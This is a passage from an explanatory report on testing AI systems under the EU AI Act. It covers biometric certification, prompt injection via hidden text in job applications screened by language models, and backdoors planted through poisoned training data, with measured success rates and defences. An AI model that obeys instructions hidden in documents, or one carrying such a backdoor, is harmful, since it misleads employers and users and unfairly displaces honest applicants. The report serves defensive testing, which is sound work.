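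The chance of a false match also rises with the number of comparisons. FIDO gives a formula for devices that store several fingerprints. If the chance of a false match with one fingerprint is F, the chance of a false match with any of B fingerprints is 1 − (1 − F)^B. If the bank's software wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, and errors are independent, the same software with a watchlist of 1,000 people would raise a false alarm for 9.5% of passers-by who are not on the list.

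### Sandboxes, real-world tests and notified bodies

Article 57 of the AI Act creates regulatory sandboxes, where a provider can develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. The watchlist provider's plan might be to test its cameras at one station entrance with volunteers, some of whom try to avoid recognition. If the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaches of the Act, but the provider remains liable for any harm to others.

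Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The provider can use the report as evidence of compliance, and notified bodies must take it "positively into account" to speed up their assessments. This is much weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Act also doesn't require any attack tests in a sandbox, so an exit report could cover only other work, such as improving data quality. Its value as evidence of resistance to attack depends on what the provider and the authority put in the plan. The report becomes public only if both agree, so outsiders may never learn what was tested.

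The Act originally required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Digital Omnibus negotiators agreed to move the deadline to August 2027, four months before the duties for Annex III uses begin. Few providers are likely to have an exit report by then.

Under Article 60, providers of systems in Annex III can also test them on real people outside a sandbox. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Providers can test police systems without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as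 long as the test doesn't harm anyone and they delete the data.

The provider runs the test, though the authority can inspect it without warning. If the authority approves the test tacitly and never inspects it, there could be very little outside supervision. Real-world tests are useful for finding ordinary errors, such as those caused by crowds or poor light, but they are weak evidence about attacks. Six months without a detected attack could mean that nobody tried or that the system missed every attempt. To test resistance to attacks, the provider would need to recruit people to play the attackers.

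Notified bodies have the strongest powers. Under Annex VII, they can see the training and test data, ask the provider for more tests, and run their own if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. As a last resort, they can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. For remote identification systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The rules for appointing notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but providers of Annex III systems won't need a notified body before December 2027.

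### Independence and its price

The main benefit of an outside tester is that the provider no longer chooses the attack. In a FIDO test, the laboratory selects the attack types, FIDO approves them, and the laboratory logs every attempt. The vendor never receives the log, but FIDO can ask to see it if questions arise. Self-testing has a poor record by comparison. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences that had been tested by their own developers.

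However, the laboratory must send the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing". This lets the vendor object to an unfair test, but also train its software on the same kinds of fake. NIST withholds the attack types, so its tests give better evidence of how a product would handle a new kind of attack.

Buyers also see certificates but not failures, because the laboratory may give its report only to the vendor and FIDO. Suppose a product accepts 8% of attempts with one type of mask, above the 7% limit. It would still have about a one in three chance of accepting 10 or fewer of 150 attempts, which is a pass for that type. If the vendor submitted the unchanged product three times, the chance of at least one such pass would be about 70%. The Department of Homeland Security's results are more informative in this respect because they include the systems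 that did badly, though under code names.

Time limits the range of attacks tested, so FIDO's laboratories don't have to test level C, which covers fakes that take experts more than a week to make. One result suggests that a system that resists elaborate attacks may still miss simpler ones. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company Aware reports that its passive system blocked every class C attack in the latest government test. But only one passive system met the overall threshold for attacks, and it wasn't Aware's, so Aware's system must have missed attacks in other classes. Those attacks are easier to mount if the programme's classes follow the same order as FIDO's levels.

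A certificate can also become outdated before it expires. The iProov certificate is valid for three and a half years after a test in mid-2024, and deepfakes have improved considerably since then. An X-ray provider that commissions an outside test should agree beforehand on which model updates and new kinds of attack will require a retest.

The laboratory's limited access matters most for poisoning. FIDO's procedure uses only the product's decisions to accept or reject a face. If poisoned training data had given the product a backdoor that accepted anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses, the product could still stop all 2,100 attacks and be certified. A notified body with access to the training data and the model could at least look for such a backdoor, though the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly it must look.

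## A hiring system: instructions hidden in applications

A language model that ranks job applications is a high-risk system under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into five stages. Software extracts the text of each CV, converts the text into a form that can be compared with the job description, scores it and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. The provider often buys the language model from another company but remains responsible for the whole system's compliance.

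The most likely attackers are the applicants, because each one submits a document to the system that evaluates them and gains from a better score.

### How a CV can give orders

The provider writes instructions for the model, such as "score this candidate from 0 to 100", and the software adds the text of the CV underneath. The model receives both as one continuous text. If the CV contains a sentence telling the model to award top marks, the model may follow it as if the provider had written it. Hiding instructions in material that a language model processes, such as a document or web page, is called indirect prompt injection. An applicant can format the sentence so that a recruiter won't see it but the software will still extract it.

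The provider can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are only more text, and Barach (2026) warns in *ResumeShield* that a model without special training will respect them only partially.

Anyone can write a hidden sentence, and it may work on many different models. An attacker who alters an X-ray imperceptibly, by contrast, needs a gradient or many queries, and the change means nothing to a person. A tester can set a limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, but text has no natural measure of size. One added sentence can change the ranking completely, while an added page may do nothing. The tester can only try a selection of sentences, and the result depends heavily on who selected them.

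### What applicants really hide

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text contained only qualifications, such as lists of skills, and no instructions. Some dated from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count both hidden qualifications and hidden instructions as prompt injection. A provider that tests its system only against hidden instructions would miss the more common kind.

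The 1% figure could be wrong in either direction. From manual checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 14% of their detector's flags were false alarms. They also read 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both this detector and a second one passed, and found no hidden text. By the rule of three, up to 3% of those 61,151 CVs could contain some, or about 1,800 CVs, twice as many as the two detectors flagged in the same test. Nobody knows how many of the hidden texts worked, because the study had no data on hiring decisions.

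### Manipulated CVs in experiments

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models a job description for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic CVs to rank. They added one of two sentences to a single CV. One praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rank the candidate first. They repeated each test 100 times with the CVs in random order.

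When all ten candidates were equally experienced, the praise moved a CV up by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. The command moved it up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. The average starting rank is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore put the manipulated CV at or near the top almost every time.

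Differences in experience gave little protection against the command. In a pool of ten candidates, half with ten years' experience and half with five, a less experienced candidate who used it gained an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. If the more experienced candidates would otherwise have taken the top five places, this moved the candidate from about eighth to between first and second, pushing other applicants down.

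*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on 150 pairs of real job postings and professional profiles. The models sorted each candidate into "no match", "potential match" or "strong match", and an attack succeeded if it raised the candidate's category. The table shows success rates for four kinds of hidden text, averaged over four positions in the CV.

| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
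|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. GPT-4o mini would look safe in a test that used only keywords, but it nearly always accepted a false statement that the job had become easier to get. The last two rows show the same model with different settings. A provider that reduces reasoning to save money would have to repeat the whole test.

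Mu and colleagues also tried two defences. One added a warning to the model's instructions to reject anyone who tries to cheat, and the other gave the model extra training to recognise instructions that don't belong. They measured how each defence affected honest applicants.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed, average of the four kinds | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
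| Warning | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

With both defences, the number of honest applicants accepted fell by 42%. Some of those no longer accepted may have been unsuitable anyway, but a security measure shouldn't change the decision on someone who hasn't attacked the system. A report that gave only the middle column would make the combination look like a clear improvement. The warning barely affected the most successful attack, false job requirements, whose success rate fell from 80.9% to 80.7%.

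### A test with paired applications

A hiring model's accuracy is hard to measure because people disagree about who is suitable. Three annotators with hiring experience sorted 61 of Mu and colleagues' job-candidate pairs into the three categories, and all agreed on only 20. The models disagreed too. On the same 463 pairs, one accepted 80% of the candidates and another accepted 20%.

A paired test avoids this problem because it doesn't need a right answer. The tester ranks a pool of applications twice, with one CV in its original form and then with hidden text added, and keeps everything else the same:

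rank gain = rank without the hidden text − rank with it

If the CV moves from eighth to third, the gain is 5 places. The qualifications haven't changed, so a consistent gain must come from the added text.

One pair of runs proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A model that ordered ten equal candidates at random would rank a CV higher with the hidden instruction than without it in 45% of paired runs, lower in 45% and the same in 10%. The tester should therefore repeat each ranking several times and include control pairs in which both versions are clean, or in which the added text is harmless and of the same length. Only a gain larger than those in the control pairs should count as an effect of the attack.

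Test results also depend on which CVs are in the pool. Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation with DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no benefit once about 80% of the CVs contained it, since they were all competing for the same top places. If every CV contains hidden text, the average rank gain is exactly zero even if the model follows every hidden instruction, so a careless provider could run such a test and report perfect resistance. Most pools should contain just one manipulated CV, and some should have candidates of similar quality, because a small advantage changes their ranking the most.

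The hidden texts should include commands, praise, false job requirements and invented qualifications, each in several phrasings. They should also cover the languages in which the provider sells the product, and combinations such as a Polish sentence in a German CV, because a filter that recognises an English command may miss its translation. Someone other than the developers should write the final set and keep it from them until the test. Barach wrote both the attacks and the filter in his benchmark, and he names this as a weakness even though he designed half of the attacks to evade the filter.

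The effect of a rank gain also depends on whether it changes who gets an interview. If the employer interviews the top five applicants, a move from ninth to sixth does not change who is interviewed, but a move from sixth to fifth takes an interview from another applicant. The provider should therefore set a maximum rate at which hidden text may get a CV onto the shortlist, then report the actual rate.

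Testing each defence on a separate set of clean applications should show how many honest applicants it removes from the shortlist. The set should include CVs likely to cause false alarms, such as one with an unusual template or one from a security specialist who works on prompt injection. Barach expects false alarms to fall unevenly on applicants, because their formatting depends on the tools and templates they have. His filter flagged none of 32 clean CVs, but with so few CVs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

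### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose the provider tests 300 vacancies, each with one manipulated CV, and the hidden text gets none of these CVs onto the shortlist. If the trials are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the success rate per attempt, for attacks like those in the test.

But the risk grows with repeated attempts, as it does for face checks. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An applicant could make 100 attempts by applying for 100 jobs at employers that use the same product. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year would also face about 100 attempts, from different people, if 1% of applications contained hidden text, as in Zhang and colleagues' data.

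The chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5% only if the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. To show this, the provider would need roughly 5,800 independent trials without a success.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of the November 2025 model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so further attempts on those kept failing.

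The same calculation can also underestimate the risk, because an applicant who rewrites the text after each failure learns from it, and may be able to practise at home on the same commercial model. The provider should therefore directly measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and let the attacker revise the text between attempts. The same principle of adaptive attack applies to image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

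### What a system card tells a hiring provider

A provider that buys its language model may hope to rely on the supplier's tests. Some suppliers publish these in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave separate results for different numbers of attack attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

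Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on 1,804 attacks collected by Gray Swan. The attacks try to make an AI agent do something harmful, such as leak private data or delete files. They succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15.

The card also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, which involved programming tasks. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version of the attacker. The table shows results for three models with reasoning on and without the extra detectors that Anthropic adds to its products.

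| Model | Weaker attacker: attempts that succeed | Scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeed | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks better than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker and much worse against the stronger one, so a buyer's choice could depend on which test they read. Counting successes per attempt also gives a very different impression from counting them per scenario. The weaker attacker succeeded in only 2.7% of its attempts on Opus 5, but with 200 attempts it succeeded at least once in two thirds of the scenarios.

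The model named in the table didn't always produce the answers. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses in Fable 5.1's test with the weaker attacker. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack in Fable 5.1's test came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A hiring provider needs to know which model answers its requests and under what conditions that changes.

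The method of these tests also suits hiring well, with its adaptive attacker, several numbers of attempts, and separate counts by attempt and by scenario. The percentages don't apply to hiring, because Anthropic tested whether an agent would carry out a forbidden action, which a program can check. The harm in hiring is a score that is slightly too high, which a model can give without obeying any command. For example, the sentence of praise that moved CVs up by four places contained no instruction. The hiring product also has its own instructions, settings and way of extracting text, and may lack the supplier's extra detectors.

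Even a perfect score depends on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September card, attacks on the same model succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with its strongest safeguards on. A supplier's card can help a provider choose a model, but the provider still has to run the paired test on its own finished system.

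### Filters, training and containment

A filter searches each CV for suspicious content before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose filters on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. One filter caught only seven of the 100, and another caught only five. The third caught 87, but it must also have flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 clean CVs. Most of the hidden text consisted of ordinary qualifications, which look harmless to a filter that checks only the words.

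Looking for signs that text has been hidden works better. One of Zhang and colleagues' own detectors compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it, and about 93% of its flags were correct. It took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 US cents per CV. The detector they used for the full search first checks features such as font size and colour, then sends only the suspicious passages to a language model. It took 1.4 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV, but only 86% of its flags were correct. It flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs, about 110 of them probably wrongly. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would have turned those people away for a decorative heading or a leftover watermark. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person, with the evidence attached.

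Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in an application, but the provider can only estimate how much less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that neither training nor filters can guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions. They propose designing the system so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action even if the model obeys it.

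Some proposed designs for CV screening isolate the reading of untrusted documents. In one, a separate run of the model reads each CV, with no access to other applications or to tools such as email. The model may only fill in fixed fields, such as a number for years of experience and a choice from a list of qualifications. Ordinary software rejects any other output, then scores the fields by a fixed rule and ranks the candidates. A hidden sentence claiming that the job requirements have changed can't change the scoring rule, because the model has no way to alter it. If the model instead wrote a free-text summary of each CV and a second model ranked the summaries, an instruction hidden in a CV could reach the second model through its summary.

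This design protects less in hiring than in many other uses. When an attacker wants an email agent to leak files, isolation prevents the leak. A dishonest applicant mainly wants a better record, and a sentence in the CV can still make the model enter 20 years of experience instead of two. The design limits the attack to a false entry in one record, which someone can check. The provider could require the model to quote the passage that supports each entry, and use software to confirm that the passage is visible on the page. This would catch hidden qualifications but not lies in the visible text. Fixed fields can also disadvantage honest applicants, since an unusual career may not fit them.

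Barach compared filtering with separation on 72 manipulated CVs. All of them worked on an undefended system, and 12 still worked after three stages of filtering. None worked when the system marked the CV as data, even without filters. But Barach used a simple program in place of a real model and wrote it to ignore commands in the marked area, so none of the CVs could have worked. He acknowledges this and claims only that separation should do better than filtering. Markers that a real model may ignore are a much weaker protection than a field that cannot hold a sentence.

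The designs support different claims.

| Design | What the provider can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | It caught a stated share of the test attacks and flagged a stated share of honest CVs | New wordings and new ways of hiding text |
| Training or warnings | Rank gain stayed below a stated limit, for a stated attacker and number of attempts | Stronger attackers, and any other version of the model |
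| Reading only what is visible on the page | Text that doesn't appear on the page never reaches the model | Visible praise, commands and lies |
| Separate reading with fixed fields | One CV can't change another's fields, the scoring rule or the rest of the system | False entries in the applicant's own record |
| Human review | Reviewers caught a stated share of planted cases at a normal workload | Tired or hurried reviewers, and cases they never see |

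The claims for visible text and fixed fields hold for any wording, provided the software enforces them correctly. The provider can support them with the design documents and ordinary software tests. The other three claims are statistical, so the provider has to repeat the measurements and rerun every attack that has worked before after each update.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist might spot a candidate who doesn't belong there, but will never see the honest applicant that candidate displaced. The provider can have recruiters also read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's scores. It can also plant some manipulated CVs in the shortlist and measure how many the recruiters catch.

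## Language models trained on poisoned data

Poisoned text in a language model's training data can affect everyone who uses the model, while a hidden sentence in a CV affects only one application. Developers first train these models on huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), then adapt them with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets (fine-tuning). Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to the pretraining data. Two studies from 2025 measured how little poisoned text an attacker needs.

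### False medical articles

In the Nature Medicine paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and co-authors used AI to write false medical articles and mixed them into The Pile, a common training dataset that includes medical papers. They generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

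This attack needs no trigger, so an ordinary question about vaccines can produce a false answer. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the articles didn't cover. Even with 0.001% misinformation, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The poison doesn't account for all of that 7%, because models trained on clean data make medical mistakes too.

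A provider who runs a similar test should state whether an increase is relative or in percentage points. Suppose the clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of questions. A relative rise of 4.8% would raise this to about 10.5%, and the provider would need roughly 60,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8%, and about 700 answers from each model would be enough.

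The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If 20 of 1,000 exam questions concern vaccines and the poison changes five answers from right to wrong, the score drops by half a percentage point. For a model that gets 80% right, random variation from the choice of questions is more than one point in either direction. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the primary safety signal and recommends testing models for medical misinformation specifically.

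Alber and co-authors propose checking the model's output instead. Their software compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so about one flag in five must have been a false alarm. In everyday use, where harmful claims are probably rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of flags.

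The check works whether an error comes from poisoning or from an honest mistake, and the provider doesn't need to find the poisoned articles. But it can only test claims that the graph covers. It could wrongly flag a new treatment, and it would probably miss an answer that is harmful because it leaves out a warning.

### 250 documents at every size

Alber and co-authors estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the poisoned share of the data stays at 0.001%, so a dataset twenty times larger requires twenty times as many articles. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows.

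They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each of three random seeds, they trained every combination once each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, for a total of 72 models.

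The poison was a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had the model continue 300 ordinary text openings with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the results. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

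The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The table converts between documents and percentages using the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents that fit within 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
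| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

If a developer promises that at most 0.001% of its training data is poisoned, the smallest model's dataset could contain up to 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. The largest model's dataset could contain 1,548, about six times as many as the attacker needed. Because a fixed percentage allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, a safety claim about this kind of attack should state a number of documents.

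Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### Other attacks, other numbers

The figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor. Even for the switch to German, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model.

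More complex behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to take a hidden action alongside its normal work from a certain date. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As in the earlier study, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, but the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750.

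Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack, planting a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single training run.

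With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the same type of trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts. The rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

It is also unclear how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on examples that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster, and 100 of them cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But a provider facing an unknown backdoor would not know which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor in the 72 models would survive realistic safety training.

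The percentage of poisoned data may still matter for attacks without a trigger. The clean data contains nothing about a made-up trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the poison. But it contains many accurate articles about vaccines, and adding more might dilute the false ones. The estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 could therefore be about right or far too high, and neither study shows which.

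Abtahi and colleagues apply the finding about counts to health care AI in general, including X-ray classifiers. Their paper argues from other people's experiments, and the 72 models behind that finding were all language models. They rate their confidence as "medium" for five of their eight attack scenarios and "low" for the other three. Their estimate that a hospital would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is also a projection.

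They do raise a practical problem that the laboratory studies leave out. Privacy law can stop a hospital from comparing records across patients and institutions, which might otherwise reveal a pattern of poisoned entries. They propose that staff investigate cases where several different models disagree, but they describe this defence as unvalidated.

### A test with planted poisons

The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 has a part on "poisoning resistance testing", and these experiments suggest what such a test could look like. Consider a provider that buys a language model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 questions and answers from hospitals, to make an assistant for doctors. The provider can poison its own data with something harmless and measure what happens:

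1. Choose several harmless poisons, such as a made-up word that makes the assistant answer in German. At least one should use an ordinary phrase as its trigger, and one should have no trigger, such as a preference for a fictitious brand of bandage.
2. Add them in rising numbers at the point where a real attacker could, before any filtering, and keep the clean data the same.
3. Count how many get past the data checks.
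4. Train several models with different random seeds at each level, including some with no poison, and keep them all apart from the product.
5. Measure each model's attack success rate, its clean accuracy, and its response to near-miss triggers, such as the made-up word with one letter changed.
6. Repeat the measurements after each later stage of training.

The near-miss test shows how precise the backdoor is. A backdoor that also reacts to words similar to its trigger is easier to discover by accident. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning made their model react to some near-misses. These reactions largely disappeared during further clean training, so the backdoor became harder to find even as it weakened.

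The table gives invented results for one poison.

| Poisons planted | Left after data checks | Models with a backdoor | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 91% |
| 50 | 20 | 0 of 5 | 91% |
| 200 | 80 | 2 of 5 | 91% |
| 800 | 320 | 5 of 5 | 90% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem. The second row shows no backdoor in five runs, but with so few runs, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 45%. The 50 planted poisons could therefore still succeed in almost half of all runs. To bring the bound below 10%, the provider would need 29 runs without a backdoor.

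In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data with different random seeds, and the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which developers normally monitor, was almost identical for all four. The researchers counted a backdoor as installed only if it worked at least 90% of the time, which suits a study of how backdoors form. A provider should use a much lower threshold, since a backdoor that works 23% of the time is still dangerous.

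Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the ratio of poisoned to clean examples affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. A test that uses too many poisoned examples could therefore make backdoors look easier to notice than they are.

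The provider can then compare the results with what an attacker could realistically add. If each hospital employee can submit at most ten examples before someone reviews them, a single insider could add far fewer than the 200 that, according to the table, produced backdoors. Twenty accounts used together would reach that number. A limit per contributor is more useful here than a limit on the share of unverified data, which would allow more unverified examples as the dataset grows.

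### When full retraining costs too much

Training 20 copies of a small fine-tuned model is affordable for many providers. Pretraining a large model even twice usually isn't.

Souly and colleagues reduced the computation needed by resuming from checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model. They took Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and trained it for a few hundred more steps on mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate test, they added poison at three different points in Pythia's training, including very near the end, and the model learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poison each time. A short continuation can therefore show how easily a model picks up a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would last through the remaining months of training.

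Another option is to plant several poisons in one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put two backdoors and several unrelated experiments into the pretraining of a single model with about a billion parameters, and both backdoors worked. But one run still uses only one random seed, and the poisons might affect each other.

Testing a smaller model also costs less, but it can be misleading. The gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every model size, but the strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A provider that tested only the smallest of these models would have badly underestimated the risk. Providers should test at least two or three sizes and check whether the success rate rises with size.

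A provider that buys a pre-trained model can run the planted-poison test only on its own fine-tuning. For the supplier's training, it has to rely on the supplier's evidence or inspect the finished model for backdoors.

Even a very good result applies only to the kinds of poison tested. The tester can easily measure whether an attack worked because they know the trigger and the intended behaviour. A real attacker's trigger could be a date, a writing style or a file path, and the number of poisoned examples needed has ranged from a few dozen to thousands. If 500 planted examples of the German backdoor have no effect, the provider has learned little about whether an attacker could make the assistant recommend a particular drug. Mathematical guarantees can cover every poison up to a stated number of examples, but they also have limits.

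### Source records, hashes and filters

The provider can also try to keep poison out of the data. If it records where the data came from, it can exclude sources it doesn't trust and, after an attack, find everything else the same contributor added.

Records for a whole website may be too coarse, though, because a page from a reputable publisher may contain a stranger's comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant text through public discussion sections. It also introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted text survives web crawling and data cleaning. A developer could use such an estimate to decide how many poisons to plant in a test.

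A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one letter in the file changes the code, so the provider can compare hashes to confirm that it is training on the data it approved. This detects tampering in storage or in transit, but not poison that was already in the data at approval. A false medical article will still match its hash if nobody has changed it since then.

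Filters have to find a few bad documents among many good ones. Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 documents in a collection of 200 million, and a filter catches 95% of them. That leaves 125, fewer than the 250 that worked in the gibberish experiment. If the attacker plants 25,000, the same filter leaves 1,250. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, the developer loses two million of them in both cases.

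How many poisoned documents a filter catches depends mostly on how odd they look. A document that turns into gibberish halfway through should be easy to find, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, written like technical documentation, that stated a false rule. It contained no conversation format to search for and, with a file path as the trigger, no strange characters either.

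Outlier detection converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, then looks for examples whose numbers differ markedly from the rest. Like other filters, it can miss poisoned examples that a careful attacker has written to resemble the others.

### Phantom Transfer

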